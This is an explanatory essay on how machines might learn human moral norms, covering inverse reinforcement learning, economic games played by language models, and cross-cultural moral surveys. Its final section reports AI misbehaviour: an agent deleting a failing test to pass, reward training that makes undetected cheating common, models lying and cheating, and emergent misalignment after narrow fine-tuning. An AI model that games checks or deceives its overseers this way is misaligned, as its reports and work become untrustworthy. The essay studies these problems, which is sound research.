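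Each agent's reward function could use a fixed list of features, such as the agent's position, whether there were onions in its own pot, and whether the other cook had an onion. With the weight on onions in the agent's own pot scaled to 1, the weight on the other cook having an onion was 0.08 for the agent trained on white participants and 0.27 for the one trained on Latino participants. The second weight is more than three times the first, but the Latino participants shared only 1.7 times as much as the white participants, so the weights don't show that one group was three times as generous.

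The researchers then moved the walls, onions and starting positions to make six new kitchens. An agent that had only memorised people's movements would fail in these, but a reward function still applies. In every kitchen, the agent trained on Latino participants assigned more reward to sharing, relative to cooking, than the other agent did. This measures the value placed on sharing rather than how often the agents shared, but according to the University of Washington, the Latino-trained agent also gave away more onions when it played.

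The last test replaced the kitchen with a donation task. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its money or give 1 unit to a poorer agent, and both had to pay expenses of 1 or 2 units. On average, the donor's salary roughly covered its expenses, while the recipient's covered only about a fifth. The donor earned a reward of 1 whenever it had any money, plus its learned weight of 0.08 or 0.27 whenever the recipient had any. It also lost a point if it ran out. The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the other trained agent, and still did when the researchers doubled the number of steps or changed the odds of high expenses. Both trained agents tended to donate more when they had plenty and the recipient had run out.

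### How much the experiment supports

The experiment shows that a machine can learn a difference in generosity between two groups from their behaviour and reproduce it in altered versions of the same game. This result is useful but small, since the study covers only one value and two groups in one country. The groups' averages differed by less than half the standard deviation within either group, so an agent that learns a group's average will predict many of its members poorly.

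The gap between the agents (0.08 versus 0.27) may partly reflect the proportion of men in each group rather than culture. Men shared more than women in the first round, and 48% of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22% of the white participants. Oliveira and colleagues found that Latino participants still shared more after controlling for gender, age and politics, but the agents learned from each group's pooled play, without that adjustment.

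Participants also received $2 regardless of how much soup they delivered, so giving away an onion lowered their score but not their pay. In the cross-cultural ultimatum games, by contrast, people divided at least a day's wages.

The donation test is the least informative part of the study, because the researchers built most of the answer into it. They decided by hand that onions in the agent's pot correspond to its own money and that an onion in the other cook's hands corresponds to money in the other agent's account, then carried the weights over. An agent that gets 0.27 for another's good fortune will donate more than one that gets 0.08 under almost any reasonable rules. It would be more interesting to know whether Latino participants also donate more than white ones in this game, which the researchers suggest testing next. The Orma gave according to their wealth in the game that reminded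 them of a harambee but not in the ultimatum game, which is good reason to doubt that one weight will carry over from onions to money.

The choice of features also limits which norms an agent can learn. People in the third round repaid help with help, a familiar norm. None of the features records what the other cook did earlier, so even an agent trained on all three rounds could not have learned to return a favour. It could only have become a little more generous to everybody. Whoever chooses the features has to know roughly what the community's norms are about before the agent can learn them.

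### Many values fit the same behaviour

The estimate w = 0.2 depends on the assumptions that β was 1 and that the player was sure her gift would help. Neither assumption came from her behaviour. If they are wrong, a different weight explains the same 27%. The table shows three explanations and what each predicts if giving becomes free.

| Explanation | w | β | Chance she thinks the gift will help | Gives when it costs 2 points | Gives when it is free |
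|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares a little | 0.2 | 1 | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Doesn't care, and plays carelessly | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 27% | 50% |
| Cares more, but doubts the gift will help | 0.4 | 1 | 50% | 27% | 73% |

An experimenter can confirm or rule out carelessness by making the gift free. But this doesn't separate the first explanation from the third, which predict the same choice at any price. The weight and the chance of helping affect the player's choice only through their product, and 0.2 × 100% equals 0.4 × 50%. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter would have to change what the player believes about her chance of helping, or ask her.

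The ultimatum game has the same difficulty, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection may offer as much as a fair-minded one. A machine that assumed all proposers had the same expectations would mistake that fear for kindness. Similarly, the Machiguenga's low offers may show either little concern for the other player or a correct expectation that the other player wouldn't mind.

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, had a representative sample of Dutch adults play for 10 euros and asked proposers how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. Most proposers offered close to half the money, whatever their background, but their reasons seemed to differ. Apparently, young, highly educated people made fair offers because they expected responders to reject lower ones, while older and less educated people did so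 because they disliked having more than the other player.

The researchers also tested a version of the model that left out the stated beliefs and assumed that proposers knew the true acceptance rates. It made people look far more selfish than they were, predicting that 67% of players in the dictator game would give nothing and almost nobody would give 4.50 euros, which was in fact the most common gift. The version with stated beliefs came much closer. But asking people for their beliefs is imperfect, because proposers thought acceptance less likely when asked how many people would accept an offer than when asked how many would reject it.

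Values may also change during a game. Some economists attribute contributions in public goods games to concern for others, and some to confusion about the rules. Earlier studies had left between a fifth and a third of players in categories with labels such as "confused" or "others". *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people using a model in which players can switch between cooperative and selfish intentions. The model classified 21.4% of the players as frequent switchers. Play that appears random under one model can be interpreted as changes of intention under another.

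All of these explanations assume that people try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without some such assumption, any values fit any behaviour. In the formula, making β negative and reversing the sign of every value leaves the probabilities unchanged. The player now wants both herself and her partner to lose points, but she reliably picks the option she likes less. No further observation of her behaviour can rule this out, because both accounts always predict the same choices.

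Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help the learner. The perverse account is only a couple of minus signs longer than the sensible one, and an account in which the player wants nothing and just follows fixed habits is simpler than both. The learner needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and it can't get these from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is behaving irrationally.

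This gives the equipment claim some support in principle, because a child needs assumptions as well as observations to learn what others value. But it does not show whether genes supply those assumptions in detail, and a programmer can supply them to a machine.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred motives are used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a machine built to imitate people doesn't need to know their true motives, as long as the motives it infers help it imitate them. Any explanation in the table is good enough for an agent that only has to play the original game. But once giving becomes free, an agent with the wrong explanation may behave differently from the people it learned from.

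### Acting on an inferred value

Even with a perfect inference, a machine would only know what people value. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that she wants coffee. The robot isn't meant to want coffee itself, so they propose giving it the fixed goal of getting the person what she wants and letting it learn what that is. It could then ask questions, and she could teach it rather than just being watched, which would remove some of the ambiguity about what she wants. A fraudster could use the same inferences to find out what a victim cares about. Because the learning method is compatible with any of these uses, a designer has to choose one.

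For each group, Oliveira and colleagues chose the most direct option and trained an agent to maximise the inferred reward function. They built in the motivation to share, so the agent did not have to develop it from knowing that people value sharing.

If one weight on a partner's onion counts as a moral value, this result is a counterexample to the transfer claim, because a value learned from human behaviour governed what the agents did even though they had no guilt, sympathy or wish for approval. An agent that observed people sharing and came to care about it unprompted would be a much stronger counterexample. The result also fits Yudkowsky's early position quite well, since somebody designed the process that made the agents care.

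The designers' substitute has an advantage over scolding. None of the features records whether anybody is watching, so these agents can't learn to share only when they might get caught keeping the onion. But the agents are rewarded when the other cook has an onion, not when the other cook does well. In this game the two go together, because the other cook turns onions into soup. An agent with the same reward would keep handing onions to a cook whose stove had broken. Yudkowsky found the same fault in Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human smiles.

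## Which moral norms language models take from human text

The agents in the onion experiment learned how much to value one thing by observing how people acted. Language models learn from text, in which people also explain their actions and judge one another's. A proposer's offer doesn't show whether she wanted to be fair or feared rejection, but she may give her reason when she writes about it.

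### How predicting text teaches norms

Suppose that in a story in the training data, Tom finds a wallet on the bus and keeps the cash. The next sentence begins, "When his grandmother heard about it, she was", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The actual word is "ashamed". Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word. A probability of 1% gives a penalty of 4.6, and 20% gives 1.6.

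At first the model may learn only that "kept the cash" often comes before words like "ashamed". This shortcut fails in a story where Tom finds his own lost wallet, or where the owner tells him to keep the money. A model can predict the grandmother's reaction in all of these stories if it represents whose money it is and that people disapprove of keeping what belongs to someone else. Over enough stories, learning the norm reduces the total penalty more than memorising phrases does, though models still learn many shortcuts.

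Excuses are especially informative about moral norms, because people seldom make them for things that nobody minds. If Tom keeps a wallet he found and tells his grandmother he was going to hand it in, he implies that he should have, and her reply shows whether the excuse works. Court reports show how seriously people take an offence, and novels describe the guilt of people who were never caught.

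A language model also has to predict writers who disagree about morality. Poker players admire a good bluff, while a preacher writing about honesty may not. To predict both, the model has to learn both sets of norms and the cues that indicate which one applies. Pretraining therefore teaches it many moralities, and the wording of a request affects which one shapes the answer. It learns some better than others, because mistakes about the norms of a community that wrote a tiny fraction of the text add little to the total training loss.

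Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, looked for signs that a model copies its moral reasoning from particular passages. They searched the public training data of OLMo 2 for phrases from the model's explanations of moral dilemmas. Only about 3% of the text in its English explanations matched the training passages word for word, and the overlap was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The search can't detect paraphrases, but the result suggests that the model mostly generalises from its training data.

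### How post-training selects among norms

Suppose a pretrained model advises someone on how to divide 10 dollars with a stranger. It recommends an even split 40% of the time, a smaller gift 40% of the time and keeping everything 20% of the time. Human judges give these answers rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

A common training method rewards the model for answers the judges like but penalises it for moving away from its pretrained habits. If the penalty has a strength of 1, the best compromise multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When the model chooses how to share something, the probability of an even split rises from 40% to 70%, and the probability of keeping everything falls from 20% to 5%. An answer that the pretrained model would never give keeps a probability of zero. This kind of training therefore selects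 among norms the model has already learned, though heavier training can also build new habits.

Some developers also write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a document that it calls a constitution. In the company's original method, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles. A model then judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and the company used these judgments as rewards in training. Anthropic based the principles it published in 2023 partly on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and included some for choosing answers less likely to offend people from non-Western cultures.

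A model given a written principle still needs norms learned from text. It can apply a principle such as "be fair" only by using what it has learned about what people call fair, and people disagree about that.

### How models play the dictator and ultimatum games

The first studies of language models in economic games, from 2023 and 2024, mostly tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now obsolete. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects their results. In one study, GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly than people do in the dictator game. It also cooperated more often than people in one-off prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of these games and people in 37%.

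Newer models are often generous in the dictator game too, in which people give away about 28% on average. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from different companies and found that most centred on an even split. When models departed from an even split, they usually gave away more than half, although Alibaba's Qwen was more inclined to keep the money. The standing instructions that companies give their chatbots also affected how much the models gave, and those written for DeepSeek made several other companies' models more generous.

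Results from the ultimatum game are much more mixed. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose how to divide sums from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. People typically offer the responder 40 to 50%.

| Model | Average offer | Change when advising a person | Change when the responder is a person |
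|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | −10 points | +7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | −1 point | −24 points |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33% | −13 points | +27 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | −72 points | −2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | +1 point | +7 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | −5 points | +13 points |

Llama 3.3 has the most human-looking average, at 44%, but the behaviour behind that average is not human-like. When it played for itself against another AI with $10 at stake, it gave away about 92%. When it advised a person in the same game, it recommended giving about 20%.

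Araujo and Uhlig suggest that post-training may have made some models too polite, which would explain offers above half. In another version of the abstract, they attribute these offers to the risk that the responder will refuse. Human offers are hard to interpret because of the same ambiguity.

Larger commercial models also vary. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the instructions from an earlier experiment in villages in north-east India. Four models always offered more than the villagers had, two always offered less, and four offered more at some stakes and less at others. The villagers offered a smaller share when more money was at stake, but only one model did so consistently. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to *Homo economicus*, as it almost always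 gave nothing as dictator and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee.

Researchers have studied rejections less, and the results vary even more. Students reject offers of 20% about half the time. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma accepted nearly any positive offer, while *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 refused almost every offer of half or less. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), simulated people run by a language model behaved much more like humans, offering 41% on average and often rejecting low offers.

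These models were all trained on a great deal of text about fairness, but they still differ in how much they offer and what they refuse. Even one model's norms can be hard to identify. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models earned more from their choices in games than was predicted from the preferences they expressed in separate questions.

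### Whether models recite published results

Thousands of papers and textbooks discuss the ultimatum game, so a model may just repeat its training text. Teo argues that models retrieve the textbook solutions to famous games instead of working them out. One of the early studies in Teo's collection found that models with better reasoning made offers closer to the theoretical solution than to human behaviour.

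But the same textbooks also report what people actually offer. A model reciting them could offer one cent because that is the solution, or 45% because that is the experimental result. Recitation is hard to rule out because it is compatible with almost any offer.

Araujo and Uhlig read the models' explanations for their offers and found little sign that the models were copying published experiments. This is weak evidence, because a model's explanation may leave out what produced the answer. The results from Polachek and colleagues are stronger evidence. People usually offer more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than they give in the dictator game, but five of the ten models did the reverse. A model that was competently reciting the human findings would be unlikely to reverse one of the best known.

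Some results do look like recitation. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed models towards sadness or disgust. Most then rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often, as people do. The paper suggests that this may be because the training data cover the game so well.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that gave away 46% of the sum in the dictator game. They gave it pairs of instructions, identical except for one word, that told it to be either generous or selfish, and recorded how its internal activity differed. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model played other games.

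The change also affected the model's offers in the ultimatum game and the lowest offer it would accept, which would be surprising if it had only memorised an answer for the dictator game. In a trust game, where a player invests money with a partner who may return some of it, the average investment rose from 16% to 43% when the researchers pushed the model towards generosity and fell to 3% when they pushed it the other way. The same push hardly affected its answers to numerical puzzles. The model therefore seems to have a fairly general representation of generosity. The experiment doesn't show why its usual gift is close to half, and it could still have learned that figure from published papers.

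An unfamiliar game would be a better test because there is no published answer for the model to repeat. Rewording a familiar game also helps, since a stable norm should hold when the wording changes. In experiments by Einwiller and colleagues, Google's Gemini was far more generous when the prompt called the money "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin", even though no human fairness norm treats the two differently.

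### Answering as a member of another society

A model might learn the norms of many societies but use only one set by default. González Bonorino and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 could switch between sets. They had GPT-4 write profiles of six small-scale societies from web pages, including the Machiguenga, the Hadza, the Aché and the Tsimane, and told GPT-3.5 to answer as a typical member of each. They asked it about offers from nothing to the whole stake, in steps of 10%, and repeated each question 100 times.

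Some of the differences between the simulated societies were in the same direction as those between the real ones. For example, the simulated Hadza rejected low offers more often than the simulated Machiguenga did, as in the real groups.

But most of the details were wrong. The real Machiguenga most often offered 15% of the money. The simulated ones agreed to offer 60% 75 times out of 100, more often than any other group, and agreed to offer 20% only 7 times. The real Tsimane accepted every offer, but the simulated ones refused 68% of offers between 10% and 30%. The simulated Aché rejected an even split 39 times out of 100, although no real Aché responder rejected any offer.

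González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the profiles may describe societies that have grown and joined the market economy since the original experiments. Larger communities punish low offers more, but this can hardly explain why someone would reject an offer of half the money.

In the dictator game, the researchers asked whether the simulated person accepted each proposed division. The simulated people accepted only 178 of 6,600 proposals across all six societies. They usually refused every kind of division, from keeping everything to giving everything away. These answers can't all express a norm about sharing, since a dictator has to choose some division. The model may have been responding to how the question was phrased.

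GPT-3.5, at least, wasn't repeating published results, because its answers in the ultimatum game look nothing like those results for five of the six societies. The researchers got comparable results from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but all three models are old. A current model would probably have memorized the published figures better, which would make a good match harder to interpret. The researchers suggest simulating a society that nobody has tested yet, recording the predictions, and then running the experiment with real people, which would avoid this problem.

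The sources are also a problem because the profiles came from pages such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic* articles, mostly by Western authors. A model that relies on these pages learns only what visitors to the Hadza found worth reporting. It may learn a lot about how the Hadza share meat and little about hunters who sneak meat home after dark to avoid sharing it.

### Moral judgments across countries

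Atari and colleagues, including Joseph Henrich, made the best-known early case that language models lean towards Western populations in *Which Humans?* (2023). They compared GPT's answers to survey questions with those of people around the world. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. They argued that researchers who call a model's behaviour "human-like" should say which humans they mean.

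Later studies tested whether models can estimate how moral opinion varies between countries. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates of about 20 models with each country's average answers in the World Values Survey, with data from 55 countries, and a Pew Research Center survey of 39. Both surveys ask how acceptable people find things such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality.

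GPT-4o's estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with the Pew data. Many older or smaller models had correlations near zero, and some had negative ones. GPT-3.5, though older than GPT-4o, did about as well. The researchers asked the GPT models for a number but calculated the other models' scores from the probabilities of words like "right" and "wrong", so comparisons between the two groups are unreliable.

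These correlations can also be high when a model captures no differences between cultures. Suppose a survey covers two countries and two topics, with ratings from −1 (never acceptable) to 1 (always acceptable). Both countries rate bribery at −0.9, but one rates divorce at 0.3 and the other at −0.3. A model that rates bribery at −0.8 and divorce at 0 for both countries misses this difference. Its ratings still have a correlation of 0.90 with the survey, because both countries rate bribery much lower than divorce. To measure knowledge of cultural differences, researchers need to compare countries on one topic at a time.

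Missing answers also distort the World Values Survey figures. People answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted missing answers as 0 before averaging. Someone who didn't answer a question about divorce therefore counts as stricter than someone who said it is never justifiable, and countries with many missing answers look more disapproving than they are.

A companion paper, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), compared how widely countries' scores spread out. The variance was 0.075 in the World Values Survey but only between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models' scores, so the models made countries seem more alike than they are. The models were all very small and are now outdated, so this result mainly shows where the field started.

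### The same model in six languages

If a model learned each community's norms from that community's text, it might apply those norms when questioned in that community's language. Farid and colleagues tested this with 13 openly available models, including some from 2026, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one set of dilemmas, speakers of each language had separately given their own judgments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with local speakers was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

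Translation can't explain the gap, because the dilemmas and judgments existed in each language from the start. But a model that understands Hindi less well would also score lower in Hindi, so the scores alone don't show that it applies English speakers' morals to Hindi speakers' problems.

The models' explanations offer some support for that interpretation. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the reasoning of the best performer, Qwen 3.5 27B. Qwen most often judged actions by their consequences in every language except Hindi, where it appealed most often to duty. The researchers also found few consistent links between the models' decisions and the moral values that people in each language community had expressed. The models seem to use much the same reasoning in most languages and to adjust it only slightly to the people who speak them.

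If 60% of people in a country consider something acceptable and 40% don't, a model that always calls it acceptable matches the majority but hides the disagreement from anyone who relies on it. Farid and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Russo and colleagues that compared the whole spread of opinion. It found that models reproduce human judgments better when people largely agree than when they are divided, and that models express a narrower range of moral values than people do.

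Since 2023, researchers have moved from asking whether models sound Western to measuring how well they match moral opinion by country, topic and language. The better models now track broad patterns reasonably well. The Western bias remains, though. Farid and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Mohammadi and colleagues, that found a gap between Western and non-Western countries. Most of these studies used small open models or older commercial ones, so the strongest current systems may do better.

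### The norms people apply to AI

Human text mostly records what people expect of one another, and they may expect something different of a machine. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports two experiments on this question with 2,658 people. In the first, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated every whole-pound split of £10 in the dictator game. Half were told that a person had made the decision, and half that a language model had made it on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for choosing the most common rating, so their answers reflect what they thought other people would approve of.

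Both groups considered an even split the most appropriate, but participants rated eight of the eleven divisions, including the even split, as less appropriate when the AI made them. The differences were larger when the AI kept more than half for its user, but even the largest, for giving away £4, was less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers such as "somewhat" and "very" appropriate.

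The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They didn't mind an AI rejecting an offer any more than a person rejecting one. They also thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from an AI than the same offer from a person, but only when the offer was more than half the money. This is odd, because nobody needs protection from a generous offer. Perhaps participants thought the AI had made a mistake with its user's money and that accepting would take advantage of the user.

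Even a model that had learned perfectly how people judge one another would therefore be slightly wrong about how they judge an AI. Both samples came from rich, English-speaking countries, and people in Lamalera or a Machiguenga village might see the matter differently.

### Which human morality

Suppose an Au villager in Papua New Guinea and a student in Los Angeles ask the same AI whether to accept 60% of a stranger's windfall. Most English text would suggest that the offer is generous and they should take it. That advice is fine for the student, but accepting may leave the villager with a debt that the stranger can call in at an awkward time. Advice to accept and advice to refuse both draw on human norms, and training on human text doesn't determine which the model should give.

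A developer could have the model follow the norms of whoever is asking. The model would need to have learned those norms, and it learns least about the communities that write least. It would also need a rule for when to follow them. In the World Values Survey, some respondents say that a man can be justified in beating his wife. A developer who doesn't want the model to agree with them has to choose a standard that overrides local opinion, and some communities will accept that standard while others won't.

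The evidence that people learn different norms in different societies makes it more plausible that a machine could learn norms too, but it also means that human data doesn't contain a single morality for the machine to learn. If genes fixed what people find fair, as the content claim holds, any large collection of human writing would reflect roughly the same standard, and a developer could rely on the data to teach it.

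## Whether learned norms govern what an AI does

Suppose a company plans to have an AI agent repair a program until it passes a set of tests. An engineer first asks the agent what programmers think of a colleague who deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault. It answers, correctly, that they would call this cheating. She then asks what it would do in that position, and it replies that it would leave the test alone and report the failure. When the agent later does the job and can't find the fault, it deletes the test.

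The model predicted the norm and stated it as its own, but didn't act on it when that conflicted with passing tests, which training had rewarded. For a model, the sacrifice in following a norm is doing worse at whatever training has rewarded, rather than losing money or being embarrassed. Surveys of models' moral views measure only what the models predict or state. Even a generous offer in the ultimatum game is close to a statement, because a model has no use for the 5 dollars it gives up.

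*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results that suggest such a gap exists. Llama-3.3-70B gave no harmful or hostile answers to a set of open-ended questions, but it scored only 56.3% for honesty on MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then gives it a reason to say something else. The two tests measure different things, so the difference between the results isn't an exact measure of hypocrisy, but it does show that a model that looks faultless when it has no reason to misbehave can do much worse when it has one.

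### Why Byrnes expects good conduct to fade

Steven Byrnes's theory of Approval Reward explains why people keep norms when nobody is watching. In the comments on his 2025 post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he and another AI researcher, Beren Millidge (who posts as beren), discussed how long models' good conduct will last. Both think today's language models behave acceptably on the whole, and Byrnes attributes this mostly to their imitation of human text.

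In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why he finds this imitation so unusual. When the next letter in a pretraining text is "a", the model becomes more likely to produce "a" in the same context, so learning to predict people is also learning to act like them. In human brains, predicting and acting are separate. Predicting what a friend will say involves expecting certain sounds, while saying it involves sending commands to one's own mouth, which a person does only if she wants to. She may take up skateboarding after seeing someone she admires do it, but may avoid it if she despises the skateboarder.

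Byrnes asks readers to imagine someone with no social motives who sees Ahmed standing in a queue and learns that people who queue get ice cream after a few minutes. If this person wants ice cream, she may queue too. But if she finds a way to push in without any trouble, nothing she has learned about Ahmed gives her a reason not to. Byrnes thinks people often wrongly assume that an agent who benefits from following norms in 95% of situations will also follow them in the other 5%.

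He expects AI to become more like this person as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation. He thinks most of the improvement so far has come from pretraining. In a partly invented example, a model has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ of producing a difficult proof before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, and 30% after post-training. Pretraining therefore supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten. This is a fair point about ability, but it is less reassuring about conduct, because the remaining factor of 300 is easily enough to make a rare vice common.

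The formula for reward training with a penalty for moving away from pretrained habits shows how this could happen. Suppose a pretrained agent cheats on 2% of hard programming tasks. Honest work passes the tests 50% of the time, and cheating passes 90% of the time. Each pass earns 1 point, except that cheating earns nothing if someone notices it. The formula now divides each behaviour's average reward by the strength of the penalty, which was 1 in the earlier example. The table shows how often the agent cheats after training, depending on whether anyone notices.

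| Strength of the penalty | Nobody detects cheating | Judges detect half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.7% |

The agent roughly keeps the habits it learned from human text if the penalty is strong, but the rewards determine almost all of its behavior if the penalty is weak. A weak penalty is harmless, or even helpful, if the judges catch enough cheating, and disastrous if they don't.

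Byrnes also doubts that human feedback removes the worst habits. It gets rid of rude and incoherent answers, but a judge can't tell lasting kindness from kindness that would end at the first good opportunity, so training strengthens both. He adds that rewarding success at checkable tasks then favours whatever works, and cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. Some of this came from faulty training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Developers can fix those tasks, but Byrnes isn't sure how much of the problem that would solve.

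His main worry is a future system that never imitates people. He calls it "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and expects it to learn from rewards and plan ahead to achieve its goals. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, presents two possible outcomes for language models. In the first, they keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and never far surpass what people have written, so another kind of AI overtakes them. In the second, developers get them to go far beyond human knowledge by having them search for whatever achieves a goal. He expects ruthlessness by default in both cases.

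A commenter objected that a model might go beyond human knowledge while keeping humanlike goals, since people have done so. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. To make progress, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that only a process that judges ideas by their results could do this for so long, and that it would gradually dilute whatever the models had learned from people. The commenter answered that human inventors also judge ideas by results, but their social instincts keep them from being ruthless. The remaining disagreement is about whether a model can imitate how people learn and change, as well as how they behave at one moment. Byrnes thinks a model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between.

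### Millidge's case for learned morality

Millidge thinks much of the morality that matters for AI comes from culture, and that people acquire it largely by prediction too. In his account, people learn their society's ideals from an enormous amount of speech and writing, then reason about them, and eventually come to feel them. His example is utilitarianism, the view that everyone's welfare counts equally. Few people before the 18th century had anything like this intuition, but some now feel it viscerally, even though human instincts can't have changed much in that time.

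Millidge also argues that inborn compassion is a poor standard. He writes that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, although people saw slaves suffer every day. This is an overstatement, since some early writers condemned slavery and the slaves themselves presumably objected to it. But many people with ordinary human instincts did accept slavery, and their descendants with the same instincts find it abhorrent. Millidge would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morals of Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen human.

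Byrnes replied that new moral ideas still draw on inborn motives. Utilitarians appeal to compassion and other movements appeal to spite or indignation, but nobody has founded a movement to make sure that trees have an even number of leaves. He also argued that people need inborn drives to want to absorb a culture at all.

The history of slavery shows that the same instincts can support opposite norms, which is good evidence against the content claim. The absence of a leaf movement suggests that culture needs an existing motive to work on, which supports the equipment claim. Neither example shows whether imitation can give a machine a substitute for that motive.

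They also disagree about unfamiliar situations. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants people to flourish and wonders whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. A person in its place would keep consulting her own feelings about what is good. An AI without such feelings has only its associations with the word "flourishing", which may support different answers. Millidge answers that Claude can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions that it must have got from somewhere. He adds that people aren't obviously good at this either. An ancient Egyptian would find modern morality deficient, partly because so few people now worship Ra. Byrnes concedes that he might have been thinking about this part of the problem wrongly.

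Others share some of Millidge's optimism. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they think six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction are wrong, including one Yudkowsky made in 2008. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* points out that older warnings were about systems pursuing specified goals, whereas developers built systems that imitate human output. Byrnes could accept much of this because he expects imitation to become less important.

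Both views predict good conduct by current models, so that conduct can't show which view is right. If Byrnes is right, conduct should get worse as rewards have more influence, especially where breaking a norm increases reward and nobody notices. A system that never imitated people should have no kindness unless somebody designed it in. If Millidge is right, norms learned from text should carry over to new situations, and training a model to be good in many ways should make it better in others, a possibility he calls "emergent alignment".

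Reinforcement learning has already grown in importance in at least one field, mathematics, where Millidge says that programs that check proofs are now a core part of how companies train models. He doesn't think good conduct is guaranteed, and he thinks researchers still have to work out how to turn a model's verbal morality into something it "feels viscerally".

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

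In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change its conduct much more widely. They trained models on examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes. The examples contained nothing about morality, but afterwards the models sometimes gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so the models had apparently picked up what the original examples implied about an assistant who would give such code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

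*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises later experiments that produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and even a very small adjustment to a network could cause it.

In the study that tested Llama-3.3-70B for honesty, training on risky financial advice raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then took the pattern of internal activity that corresponded to honesty in the original model and used it to steer the retrained one. With two versions of this method, the honesty score rose to 79.4% and 74.6%, and misaligned answers fell to 24.2% and 20.8%. The retrained model therefore still seemed to represent honesty in much the same way as before, but the representation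 had less influence on its answers, which is close to the difference between knowing a norm and acting on it.

There are at least two explanations for why the damage spreads. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training erodes the alignment that earlier training produced. If so, a retrained model should answer more like it did before developers aligned it. Millidge suggests instead that models have a concept of general evil that connects bad code, false medical advice and support for Hitler, so training on one strengthens the others.

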